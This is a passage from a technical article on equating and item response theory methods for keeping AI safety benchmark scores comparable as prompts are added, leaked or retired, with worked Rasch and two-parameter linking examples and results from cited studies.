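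Even good methods are less accurate with small samples. With 50 candidates per form, a quarter of each form shared and groups about 0.4 standard deviations apart, the best of the 69 methods that Benton and Carroll tried had an average error of 2.55% of the marks. With 2,000 candidates, the best method's error was 0.81%. Identity equating did worse on average than 38 of the other methods in every scenario, although Benton and Carroll note that it might do better when there is outside evidence that the forms are similar. Mean equating always did worse than at least one method that fixes the ends of the scale.

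A developer with few models gains more by giving both forms to the same panel of models. If ten models take both forms and their scores correlate at 0.95, the standard error of the average difference in difficulty is about 1 point. No anchor is necessary as long as the panel is representative of the product.

### When total scores are enough

A safety team can equate from total scores alone if it has two complete forms written to the same specification and can run one panel of models on both. Mean equating is often enough when the panel's average is well away from 0% and 100% and the team mainly wants to compare models near that average, and its arithmetic is easy to check. Chained linear equating is a reasonable second choice when the team has two panels of at least a few dozen models and a long anchor that resembles the forms.

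Total scores are not enough when the pool changes a few prompts at a time. A total score applies only to one set of prompts, so removing 15 leaked prompts creates a new form. The team could rescore old responses without those prompts, but it couldn't predict the difficulty of a form that combines the remaining prompts with new ones. Total scores also don't show which anchor prompt has become easier. To predict a form's difficulty and identify anchors that have changed, the team needs each item's difficulty on a common scale, which item response theory can provide.

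Item-level models also handle large differences between groups better if there is enough data. In Benton and Carroll's study, they were the most accurate methods when the groups differed in ability and each form had 500 or more candidates. With 50 or 100 candidates, the more flexible models sometimes gave very poor results, but a simpler model that estimates only each item's difficulty, and not how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates, was still among the best.

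## Equating with item response theory

Item response theory replaces the total score with a separate prediction for each prompt. It gives every model a trait level θ and every prompt a difficulty b, places both on one scale, and predicts the chance of a safe response from the distance between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, nothing else matters:

$$P(\text{safe response})=\sigma(\theta-b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

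Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks. The scale's unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a safe response. A model whose θ equals the prompt's difficulty responds safely half the time. A model one logit above that difficulty responds safely 73% of the time, and a model three logits above it does so 95% of the time.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance rises around b. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, below which the chance never falls:

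$$P=\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)\qquad\qquad P=c+(1-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

The floor suits multiple-choice questions, where someone guessing among four options gets about a quarter of them right. A lenient grader could have a similar effect on a safety prompt by passing some unsafe responses, whichever model wrote them.

Moses notes that some versions of these formulas multiply the discrimination, a, by a constant, 1.702. Two teams can therefore report discriminations of 1.0 and 1.7 for the same curve, so published values need checking before anyone compares them.

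### Reading a prompt's curve

Suppose a prompt asks for a working phishing email as part of a short story, and calibration gives it a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. A second prompt is equally difficult but has a discrimination of only 0.5. Both prompts are invented, and the two-parameter model predicts these safe-response rates:

| Trait level θ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
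| Sharp prompt (a = 1.5) | 10% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 90% |
| Flat prompt (a = 0.5) | 32% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 68% |

The sharp prompt separates a model at 0 from a model at 1 by 36 points, compared with 12 for the flat prompt. A prompt's difficulty is how hard it is to respond to safely. Even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely to a prompt with high difficulty, as Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*.

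### Which model to use

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes two convenient properties of the Rasch model. First, a model's total score on a given set of prompts contains all the information its responses give about its θ, so it doesn't matter which prompts it passed. Second, prompt difficulty cancels out of any comparison between two models. If one model is 0.4 logits above another, its odds of a safe response are 1.5 times as high on every prompt. In the two-parameter model, this ratio depends on the prompt's discrimination, and passing a more discriminating prompt counts for more.

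Safety prompts seem to differ in discrimination. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted these models to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Adding a floor improved the fit only on HarmBench, and only by one of two criteria. They chose the two-parameter model, although equal discriminations scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks by the criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

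That disagreement is partly about sample size. Cook and Eignor (1991) report in their teaching module, *IRT Equating Methods*, that the SAT typically used 2,500 to 3,000 people per item to calibrate the three-parameter model. No safety team has that many language models. A developer with a few dozen language models may do better with the Rasch model, even though it is wrong in detail, because it requires estimating only one number per prompt. Benton and Carroll's results with 50 or 100 candidates are consistent with this. A later section examines how well these models fit language-model data.

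### Why two calibrations don't share a scale

Calibration estimates the trait levels and the item properties together, and the responses don't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. If an analyst adds 5 to every θ and every b, each difference θ − b stays the same, and so does every predicted response. The analyst can also stretch the scale, as long as the discriminations shrink to match. Cook and Eignor show this by transforming all three quantities with a slope A and an intercept B:

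$$\theta^*=A\theta+B,\qquad b^*=Ab+B,\qquad a^*=\frac{a}{A}$$

$$a^*(\theta^*-b^*)=\frac{a}{A}\big(A\theta+B-Ab-B\big)=a(\theta-b)$$

The floor c doesn't change, because it is a probability and not a position on the scale.

A calibration program has to set the zero point and unit of the θ scale by convention. LOGIST, the program Cook and Eignor used, sets the average θ of the group that answered the items to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If a developer calibrates the spring form on an old panel of models and the autumn form on a new, safer panel, both panels will average 0, so the new panel's improvement will instead show up as lower difficulties for the anchor prompts.

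Stocking and Lord (1982) described the problem in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*: estimates for the same items differ between two data sets because each calibration defines its own scale. The two scales are related in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit are, by a slope and an intercept:

$$\theta_{\text{old}}=A\,\theta_{\text{new}}+B$$

Linking the two calibrations means finding A and B. The anchor prompts make this possible because they have estimates on both scales.

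### An example with three anchors

In the Rasch model, every discrimination is 1, which fixes the unit, so A is 1 and only B is unknown. Suppose three anchor prompts have these difficulties:

| Anchor | Old calibration | New calibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

B is the difference between the averages, 0.4. The developer adds 0.4 to every θ and every difficulty from the new calibration, so a new prompt with a difficulty of 1.1 on the new scale has a difficulty of 1.5 on the old one. The new panel averages 0 on the new scale and 0.4 on the old scale. The old panel averages 0 on the old scale, so the new panel is 0.4 logits safer on average.

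The pass rates show the same gain. An average model from the old panel passes the three anchors 73%, 50% and 27% of the time, and one from the new panel passes them 80%, 60% and 35% of the time. The calculation treats the whole gain as an improvement in the models. If the anchors had leaked, the same 0.4 would appear with no improvement in safety. A later section returns to this example with one leaked anchor.

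Real estimates are never this consistent. The three differences might be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and B would still be 0.4, but the developer would have much less reason to trust that value.

### Finding A and B from item properties

With the two-parameter model, the units can differ too, so the developer needs both constants. If the anchors haven't changed, each one satisfies

$$b_{\text{old}}=A\,b_{\text{new}}+B$$

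Averaging over the anchors gives one equation. Taking standard deviations gives another, in which B disappears because adding a constant doesn't change a spread. Writing μ for the average and s for the standard deviation over the anchors, the solution is

$$A=\frac{s(b_{\text{old}})}{s(b_{\text{new}})},\qquad B=\mu(b_{\text{old}})-A\,\mu(b_{\text{new}})$$

Mean-sigma linking applies the linear equating formula to item difficulties instead of test scores. In Cook and Eignor's example, 20 anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in one calibration, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the other. The slope A is 1.06/0.97 = 1.09, and the intercept B is 0.76 − 1.09 × 0.43 = 0.29. A test-taker at 1.00 on the second scale is at 1.38 on the first.

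Mean-mean linking gets A from the discriminations instead. Since the old discrimination is the new one divided by A, the same must be true of their averages:

$$A=\frac{\mu(a_{\text{new}})}{\mu(a_{\text{old}})}$$

B then follows from the average difficulties, as before. If the estimates were perfect, both methods would give the same answer. The two methods agree in an exercise by Cook and Eignor with three shared items, where the difficulties and the discriminations both give an A of 1.5.

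With real data they usually disagree, because every estimate contains error. Cook and Eignor write that analysts mostly use difficulties because these are the most stable estimates. Discriminations can be very unstable with few test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, calibrated the prompts on each half, and picked the 25 with the highest discrimination on the first half. On the second half, those prompts kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination for AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and 38% for HarmBench. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

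### Matching curves instead of parameters

Two other methods compare whole item curves. The developer takes each anchor's curve from the old calibration, and then draws its curve from the new calibration after converting the item's properties with trial values of A and B. A computer searches for the values that bring the two sets of curves closest together. Writing P(old) and P(new→old) for the two curves of anchor j, Haebara's method minimises

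$$\sum_{\theta} w(\theta)\sum_{j}\Big[P_j^{\text{old}}(\theta)-P_j^{\text{new}\to\text{old}}(\theta)\Big]^2$$

and the Stocking-Lord method minimises

$$\sum_{\theta} w(\theta)\Big[\sum_{j}P_j^{\text{old}}(\theta)-\sum_{j}P_j^{\text{new}\to\text{old}}(\theta)\Big]^2$$

The outer sum runs over a range of trait levels, and the weights w(θ) are usually largest where test-takers are most common. Haebara's method squares the gap for each anchor item separately. The Stocking-Lord method first adds up the anchor items' curves to get the expected total score on the anchor, then squares the gap between the totals. If one item's converted curve is five points too high and another's is five points too low at the same trait level, the errors cancel in the Stocking-Lord criterion, while Haebara's counts both.

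As written, both formulas treat the old estimates as exact. Weeks's (2010) guide to the free linking program *plink* describes a symmetric version that also converts the old curves to the new scale and adds the two sums of squares. This version meets the symmetry requirement because the link no longer depends on which calibration came first.

Matching curves is steadier because quite different item properties can produce nearly the same curve. Suppose a prompt has a difficulty of −2 and a discrimination of 1, and all the models in the panel lie between 0 and 2. A prompt with a difficulty of −2.6 and a discrimination of 0.8 would have a safe-response rate within about one percentage point of the first prompt's across that range. The panel's responses would hardly distinguish the two, so a second calibration could easily assign the second pair of values to the first prompt.

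Now suppose that this prompt is one of five anchors with old difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. All the discriminations are 1, nothing has changed, and the other four estimates are exactly right. Mean-sigma linking uses only the difficulties, so the error in the −2.6 directly affects the result. It gives A = 0.89 and B = 0.11, when the correct values are 1 and 0. This falsely moves a model at 0 up by about 0.1 logits and a model at 2 down by about 0.1. A curve-matching method with its weights on the range from 0 to 2 would move them by only about 0.01, because the curves barely differ there.

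The 2018 study *Exploring the Accuracy of MIRT Scale Linking Procedures for Mixed-format Tests* describes Stocking-Lord as one of the most commonly used and recommended linking methods. Curve matching isn't always the most accurate approach, though. *Equalização das escalas NESSCA e SARA* (2020) linked two clinical scales that rate the severity of Machado-Joseph disease, an inherited movement disorder. For patients left out of the calibration, mean-sigma and Stocking-Lord gave the smallest errors and Haebara's method the largest. One pair of clinical scales isn't enough to rank the methods, but a developer can compute all four links with little computation, and a large disagreement between them is a reason to inspect the anchors.

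### Separate, concurrent and fixed parameter calibration

Everything so far assumes separate calibration, in which the developer fits each form on its own and then links the results. Two methods avoid the linking step.

In concurrent calibration, the developer fits both forms in a single run. The program treats the prompts a model didn't take as missing data and estimates one difficulty and one discrimination for each anchor from both panels' responses, which puts all the estimates on the same scale. The program should allow the two panels to have different averages, because assuming equal averages would remove the difference that the developer wants to measure.

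In fixed parameter calibration, the developer fits only the new data and holds the anchors at their old values. In the three-anchor example, the program would keep the difficulties at −1, 0 and 1 and estimate everything else. The new panel's average would come out at 0.4 directly, provided the program estimates it instead of setting it to 0.

| Method | What the developer fits | What the anchors must satisfy | Main drawback |
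|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Each form alone, then A and B | They are as hard as before on average | The link adds an error of its own |
| Concurrent | Both forms together | Each has the same properties on both occasions | Old estimates shift with every refit, and changed anchors are harder to see |
| Fixed parameter | The new form, with old anchor values | Each still has its old properties | Errors in the old values carry over to the new items |

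Separate calibration has an advantage for safety tests because it produces two estimates of every anchor. A developer can compare them, as in the three-anchor table, and see which prompts have moved. Concurrent calibration uses the data more efficiently if the anchors are stable, because both panels help to estimate them, but it blends an unstable prompt's old and new behaviour into one value.

Separate calibration also requires a weaker assumption about the anchors. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a method that resembles fixed parameter calibration but uses the old item estimates as a starting point for the next round. That method assumes that every reused item is stable, whereas a link fitted to all the anchors together assumes only that the set as a whole is stable. In the Rasch example,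 if one anchor became 0.3 logits harder and another 0.3 logits easier, B would still be 0.4.

Jewsbury and colleagues tested a separate-calibration method on a year of data from the Duolingo English Test. They calibrated each quarter separately, put the results on one scale with a version of Haebara's method that reduces the influence of outlying anchors, and combined the estimates. Item locations, which correspond to difficulties here, correlated 0.998 with those from a single fit to the whole year. This is good evidence that separate calibration can lose little accuracy. However, each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers and tens of thousands of items, and the link would be far noisier with a panel of 40 models. The choice of method also matters more when a pool goes through many rounds of calibration, which the next section covers.

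A developer can skip the linking step if one fixed panel answers both forms, as in the single-group design. The panel's average and spread are the same in both calibrations, so the estimates already share a scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calls this common-person linking.

Each of these methods applies old item properties to new models. Spagliardi and colleagues found that difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models that supplied the responses, and advise against treating them as intrinsic to the prompts. This conflicts with the main theoretical attraction of item response theory, which is that item properties don't depend on who took the test. That independence holds only where the item response model fits the data, so a developer should recalibrate the anchors on current models instead of relying on values from an old panel.

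### Turning θ back into a percentage

Once both forms share a scale, a developer could report θ and stop there. But a reader of a system card will find "0.1 logits" hard to interpret, and a release rule probably sets its threshold as a percentage. True-score equating translates between the two. The expected number of safe responses on a form is the sum of the chances on its prompts:

$$T(\theta)=\sum_j P_j(\theta)$$

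The test characteristic curve plots this sum against θ. To convert a score on the new form, the developer finds the θ at which the new form's curve equals that score, then takes the value of the old form's curve at the same θ.

Suppose the spring and autumn forms each have 100 prompts that fit the Rasch model, and the three anchors from the earlier example are given alongside them but don't count towards the score. The autumn snapshot has a θ of −0.3 on the new scale, and adding B converts this to 0.1 on the old scale.

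| Prompt difficulty (old scale) | Chance of a safe response at θ = 0.1 | Spring prompts | Autumn prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.7% | 40 | 25 |
| −2 | 89.1% | 40 | 40 |
| −1 | 75.0% | 20 | 35 |
| **Expected score** | | **89%** | **86%** |

The autumn snapshot's 86% corresponds to 89% on the spring form, as in the running example. The spring snapshot's 90% corresponds to a θ of about 0.2, so the product's θ has fallen by roughly 0.1 logits, or one percentage point on the spring form.

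The correction also changes along the scale. A model at θ = −1 would score about 74% in spring and 69% in autumn, a gap of nearly 6 points, while at θ = 2 the gap is only 0.6 points. Equipercentile equating can also follow such a curve, but it needs test-takers at every score. The IRT curve also can't produce an impossible score, whereas the linear methods turned a 99 into a 102.

In Cook and Eignor's example from a longer exam, the new form is slightly easier than the old one. A score of 45 on the new form corresponds to a θ of 1.59, which corresponds to a score of 43.3 on the old form. The exam's existing reporting table converts 43.3 to a scaled score of 660.

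They also point out that a question can easily be dropped after the test, which was a problem with total scores. Suppose the developer finds that 15 of the autumn prompts with a difficulty of −1 had leaked. It removes them, re-estimates the snapshot's θ from the other 85 and adds up the remaining curves. If θ is still 0.1, the expected score on the shortened form is 88%, and the equivalent on the full spring form is still 89%. Adding up the curves also predicts the score on a form that nobody has taken yet, as long as its prompts have calibrated values.

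One weakness of true-score equating is that it converts expected scores, while a developer applies it to the score the snapshot actually got, which is partly luck. Cook and Eignor concede that there is no theoretical justification for this, although they cite research in which the results were reasonable. Moses describes an alternative, observed-score equating, which uses the item curves to predict the whole distribution of scores on each form, including the effects of luck, for a chosen population of test-takers. It then matches the two distributions by percentile. The developer must therefore specify a population of models. True-score equating also can't convert the score of a snapshot that passes every prompt, because the expected score reaches 100% only at an infinite θ.

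Cook and Eignor warn that no method can equate tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability, although many practitioners believe item response theory can. The formulas will produce linking constants A and B for any two forms that share a few prompts, even if the forms measure different things.

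## Keeping one scale while prompts are added and retired

A team that refreshes its prompts twice a year needs to link each new form to an earlier one. After a few years the current form may share no prompts with the first, and the team can compare the two only through the forms in between. Exam boards call this series of links an equating chain. Puhan (2007), in *Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores*, warned that error can build up along a chain until scores from two periods are no longer comparable.

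In the Rasch model the links simply add up. Suppose converting from the autumn scale to the original spring scale adds 0.4 logits, as in the three-anchor example, and converting from the next spring's scale to the autumn scale adds 0.2. A snapshot at 0.1 on the newest scale is then at 0.3 on the autumn scale and 0.7 on the original one. In the two-parameter model each link also has a slope, and the slopes multiply:

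$$\theta_1=A_2\theta_2+B_2,\quad \theta_2=A_3\theta_3+B_3\quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_1=A_2A_3\,\theta_3+(A_2B_3+B_2)$$

An early mistake therefore affects everything after it. If the developer estimates A₂ at 1.1 when the right value is 1.0, every later snapshot ends up 10% too far from the autumn zero point, even if the later links are exact.

In *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011) used data from 44 SAT administrations to compare conversions based on only one link per form with the SAT's operational conversions. The single-link conversions drifted further from the operational ones as equatings accumulated. They explain this as a random walk, in which each link adds chance error and nothing corrects the total. Because the study did not observe equating error directly, it shows that single-link chains drift, but not how far each one was from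 the true conversion.

Linking test forms through fewer intermediate forms generally reduces equating error. In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating* (December 2025), Wiberg linked the last of four sittings of Sweden's university admissions test to the first by four routes: directly, through either of the sittings in between, and through both. On the real data, the routes gave similar scores because the score distributions were much alike. In simulations of 39 scenarios, the longest route consistently had the largest errors and the direct link generally had the smallest. The routes disagreed more when the forms differed in difficulty and the groups differed in ability, as usually happens when a developer makes its prompts harder while also updating its model.

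Wiberg's direct link was possible because every group took the same anchor, but Wiberg notes that repeated use raises the risk that test-takers will know the anchor in advance. The standard rules for planning links, which Wiberg takes from a textbook by Kolen and Brennan, conflict in the same way. They call for few links between successive sittings and back to the first form, but also for not linking back to the same old form too often. Another rule is to link forms from the same time of year, because candidates who sit in the same season tend to be alike. Similarly, a developer can try to link forms through AI models that resemble each other.

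### Recalibrating everything or freezing the old values

After each refresh, the developer can either refit the model to all the responses it has ever collected, which is called concurrent calibration, or keep the existing item properties fixed and estimate only those of the new prompts.

Refitting changes old scores. Suppose the spring form has 100 prompts, and 20 of them turn out to be easier for newer models than they were for the spring panel. A joint fit gives those 20 a compromise difficulty, say 0.3 logits below the old one, and leaves the other 80 unchanged. The average difficulty of the form falls by 0.06 logits. The spring snapshot's θ falls by roughly 0.06 too, even though its responses haven't changed, because its passes now count as passes on easier prompts. That is more than half the 0.1-logit fall in the running example.

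METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR refreshed its tasks and testing software, its estimates for older models fell, and the estimated time for this length to double since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. Scores can also change when the tasks stay the same. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model that lowered recent models' results by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which changed the trend as well as the level.

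Freezing the old values keeps published scores unchanged, but it makes errors in the first calibration permanent. Suppose the developer has ten anchor prompts, and calibration on the first panel set the difficulty of one of them 0.3 logits too high. The anchors are then 0.03 logits too hard on average, so the next panel looks about 0.03 logits safer than it is, and the prompts calibrated on that panel also come out about 0.03 logits too hard. Some of those prompts later become anchors, so the error persists after the developer retires the faulty prompt. Freezing also leaves item parameter drift uncorrected, because a prompt that has become easier keeps its old difficulty.

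A developer can also refit and then re-score every old model on the new values, so that the whole trend changes together. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, plan to do this for their benchmark of 820 reasoning problems at Meta if a public problem turns out to have been memorised. They would retire the problem, recalibrate on the rest and re-score the published leaderboard, with a version tag on each release. This requires a record of each old model's response to every problem, not just its total score.

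Patel and colleagues also tested how well frozen values work for a model that didn't help to set them. They removed each of 47 configurations (a model at a particular thinking level) in turn, refitted the problems' values on the other 46 and scored the missing one. No configuration's trait level moved by more than 0.063 logits, on a leaderboard about 3 logits wide. But the 47 configurations came from only 22 models, so the fit often still included the same model at another thinking level. That is an easier case than a new model trained by new methods.

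### Freezing over a long series: *Growing Pains*

In April 2026, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, tested frozen values over a long series of additions. They used a multidimensional two-parameter model, which gives each language model several trait levels instead of one:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2+\dots+d)$$

Each question has a discrimination for every trait, and an intercept d that takes the place of difficulty. If a model is at 1 on one trait and −0.5 on another, and a question has discriminations of 1.2 and 0.4 and an intercept of 0.3, the sum is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.3, and the chance of a correct answer is 79%. Strength on one trait can make up for weakness on another. Linking is also harder with several traits, because an analyst can rotate the axes, as well as shift and stretch them, without changing any prediction. Frozen anchors hold the axes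 in place.

Habba and colleagues start by fitting one dataset on a set of reference models. They group its questions into clusters with similar properties and keep the most representative question from each cluster as an anchor. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate its questions' parameters while holding those of all earlier anchors fixed, then pick anchors from it in the same way. A new model answers only the anchors collected so far. They estimate its trait levels from those answers and use the fitted curves to predict its accuracy on the full datasets.

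They tested this on two existing collections of results. One covered 395 models on six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The other covered 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They added the datasets one at a time in random order and compared each model's predicted accuracy with its real accuracy. With 100 anchors per dataset, the average error was 2 to 3 percentage points and stayed about the same as the chain grew. The six leaderboard datasets used 600 anchors in total, out of roughly 28,900 questions.

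The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and real accuracy, where 1 means that the models come out in exactly the right order.

| Method | Open LLM Leaderboard: 25 anchors | 100 | 200 | MMLU: 10 anchors | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, no item model | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Refit everything each time | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
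| Freeze old anchors | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Freezing was about as accurate as refitting and took less computation, because the computation needed for refitting grew with every dataset. It did slightly better than a random sample of questions on the leaderboard (0.94 against 0.91 with 100 anchors) and no better on MMLU with 25 or more anchors. A developer that only wants to rank models on a single new dataset could run a few hundred random questions and skip the item model.

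The choice of anchors mattered more. When Habba and colleagues chose the questions with the highest discrimination instead of one from each cluster, the error rose substantially because those questions covered only a narrow range. Fixing the highest discrimination estimates would also build chance error into the scale, since those estimates shrank on a second set of models in the safety data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

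On the leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 reference models and about 100 were needed, although 25 were enough on MMLU. A safety team could assemble 100 open-weight models, but it would have to run enough of them on every new batch of prompts.

The simulation leaves out the hardest parts of running a safety pool. It never retires an anchor, and no anchor leaks partway through the chain. The datasets are older capability benchmarks in random order, so refreshes don't tend to get harder over time. All the responses existed before the simulated chain began, so the study compares many models without following any of them through updates. The error is also too large to detect the change in the running example, where the product's safe-response rate fell by one point. Two snapshots of one product might share some of the prediction error, which would cancel in a comparison, but the study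 doesn't test this.

### Freezing the panel

A fixed panel of reference models can keep the scale without linking each test version to the one before. Wang, Yu and Zhang (*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, 2026) use this method for prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and for three other categories, including over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). They ran nine reference models 40 times on each prompt and fitted a Rasch model. To add a prompt later, they run the same nine models on it and estimate its difficulty from the responses and the models' known trait levels. This places every new prompt directly on the original scale, even in the tenth round, and prompts can be retired without replacement.

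Nine models is far fewer than the 100 in *Growing Pains*, but the Rasch model estimates only one number per prompt, its difficulty. With 360 responses, the chance error in that estimate is at least about 0.1 logits. More runs of the same nine models would reduce this error but wouldn't show whether the prompt is equally hard for other kinds of models. Also, once the product is much safer than every panel model, the panel's responses provide little information about the prompts that are difficult for the product.

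### Combining separate calibrations

Jewsbury and colleagues put all four quarterly calibrations of the Duolingo English Test on the third quarter's scale without refitting the whole history or freezing old values. Each update takes only as much computation as the new quarter's data requires.

Jewsbury and colleagues used Bayesian calibrations, each of which produces many plausible sets of item properties, called posterior draws, rather than one best estimate. They solved the link separately for 200 draws of each quarter and applied each solution to its own draw. If the anchors give B = 0.35 in one draw and 0.45 in another, that spread carries over into the linked difficulty of every item. A single link computed from the average values would leave out this variation.

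They first screened the anchors in two steps. They dropped any whose estimates hadn't converged. Then they made a rough mean-sigma link, and up to five times they removed the 10% of anchors furthest from the link and linked again.

Combining the quarters needs one correction. Each quarter's estimate mixes the responses with a prior, a starting guess based on the item's content, so adding up four quarters counts the prior four times. Writing Λ for the precision of an estimate (one divided by its variance) and Ω for the precision of a prior, the corrected total is

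$$\Lambda_{\text{combined}}=\sum_m\Lambda_m-\sum_m\Omega_m+\Omega^*$$

where Ω* is a single replacement prior. Suppose the prior has a precision of 4 and each quarter's responses add 5. Each quarter then has a precision of 9, and the four add up to 36. Removing four priors and putting one back leaves 24. The standard deviation is 0.20, where the uncorrected sum would have given 0.17 and made the item look better known than it is.

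To check the method, they fitted all four quarters together, with a separate ability distribution for each. Item locations correlated 0.998 with those from this pooled fit, and the logarithms of discrimination correlated 0.991. The stated uncertainties were on average 2 to 9% too small. Even with hundreds of thousands of test-takers, the average ability in a quarter differed from the pooled fit by up to 0.08 units, so a shift of 0.1 would be hard to establish.

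The method needs only aggregate anchor invariance, the weaker assumption that the anchors are stable as a set. Jewsbury and colleagues estimate every item afresh each quarter and use the anchors only to find A and B. If a programme instead started from last quarter's estimates, the new estimate for an item that had become easier would be pulled back towards its old value. A single changed item has little effect on A and B, and the linking criterion further reduces the influence of outliers, but the item's own final value is still a blend of its old and new behaviour.

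Leakage breaks this assumption more easily than ordinary change does. Ordinary changes in difficulty may cancel out, but leaked prompts nearly always get easier. Comparing the results with the pooled fit wouldn't reveal the problem, because both analyses rely on the same repeated items and would share the error. The combination formula also assumes different test-takers in each quarter. If a safety team runs the same panel every round, the formula would count the panel's peculiarities several times, so the team should link through the panel directly.

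### Retiring an anchor without breaking the chain

A developer can safely retire an anchor once other prompts can replace it. Those prompts need to have run alongside it for at least one round while it was still sound, so that their difficulties are known on the old scale. One way to arrange this is to overlap generations of anchors, as in the plan below, where each letter is a block of anchor prompts. Every round retires the oldest block and adds a new one, so from block C on, each block serves for three rounds.

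| Round | Anchor blocks | Shared with the previous form | Shared with the form two rounds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | | |
| 2 | B, C, D | B, C | |
| 3 | C, D, E | C, D | C |
| 4 | D, E, F | D, E | D |
| 5 | E, F, G | E, F | E |

The forms in rounds 1 and 4 share no prompts, but they are linked through the forms in between. Retired prompts keep their calibrated difficulties, so the developer can still calculate the latest snapshot's expected score on the first spring form without running those prompts.

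Each form from round 3 on connects directly to two earlier forms, so the form in round 9 can be linked to the one in round 1 in four steps instead of eight. The extra connections also provide a check on the conversions between rounds. In the Rasch model, suppose converting from round 4 to round 3 using block E adds 0.2 logits, and converting from round 3 to round 2 using block C adds 0.3, for a total of 0.5. Block D was on the forms in both round 4 and round 2, so it gives a direct conversion, which should also add about 0.5.

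If block D leaked after round 3 and its prompts became 0.3 logits easier, the direct conversion would be 0.8. The gap between the two routes would show that something is wrong, but not which block is at fault. Block D was also on the form in round 3, and its results match block C's between rounds 2 and 3 but differ from block E's between rounds 3 and 4. The problem therefore arose in the last interval, in D or E. D is the more likely source because leakage makes prompts easier and D has been in use longer, and running the reference panel on both blocks can help settle the question. If D and E had leaked to the same degree, both routes would give 0.8, and only the reference panel could reveal the problem.

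Two routes never give exactly the same answer. *Testing for differences in chain equating* (Battauz, 2022) separates differences due to random error from those due to systematic error, which makes a scale drift. The developer should therefore compare the gap between the routes with the random error of both. When the gap is within that error, averaging the links makes the result depend less on any one old form.

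Evidence from exams supports linking each new form to more than one old form. Moses reports that from 1994 to 2016 the SAT linked each new form to four old ones. Liu, Guo and Dorans (2014), in *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking*, recommend multiple links whenever possible. In Wiberg's summary of their results, linking to a single old form caused the most drift, while linking to two or three gave steadier conversions. Wiberg presents this as a different conclusion from the one in favour of the simplest plan, but the two are compatible, because the earlier conclusion concerns the number of steps in a route and this one concerns the number of routes. A form linked directly to two well-established old forms follows both pieces of advice.

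Multiple links don't remove all drift. Liu, Curley and Low (*A Scale Drift Study*, 2009) gave SAT forms from 1994 and 2001 again in 2005 and equated them directly. Compared with the old conversion, the verbal scale had drifted up and the mathematics scale down by a similar amount, even though the SAT was using four links per form in those years. Guo, Liu and colleagues (*The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, 2012) repeated the exercise with forms from 2005 and 2010 and found at most a moderate upward drift.

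A safety team can run the same check using open-weight models whose training ended before the first form existed. Its current product is unsuitable because it may have been trained on the oldest prompts. Running the open-weight models on both the first form and the latest one links the two in a single step, and the team can compare that link with the one from the chain.

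## When nearly every model passes

Every link described so far depends on prompts that some models pass and others fail. As models get safer, a pool runs out of such prompts. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results on its saturated set of disallowed requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a database of AI benchmarks, also marks the benchmark it describes as saturated. That benchmark's prompts come from conversations in which human testers tried to get harmful answers out of a model.

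Item response theory puts a number on the loss. The information in one response, which measures how precisely it locates a model on the trait scale, is

$$I(\theta)=a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where a is the prompt's discrimination and p is the model's chance of a safe response. Information adds up over prompts, and the standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total. In the Rasch model a is 1, so a prompt the model passes 99% of the time carries about one twenty-fifth of the information of one it passes half the time.

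| Chance of a safe response | Information per prompt (Rasch) | Prompts needed to match 100 prompts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | about 25,000 |

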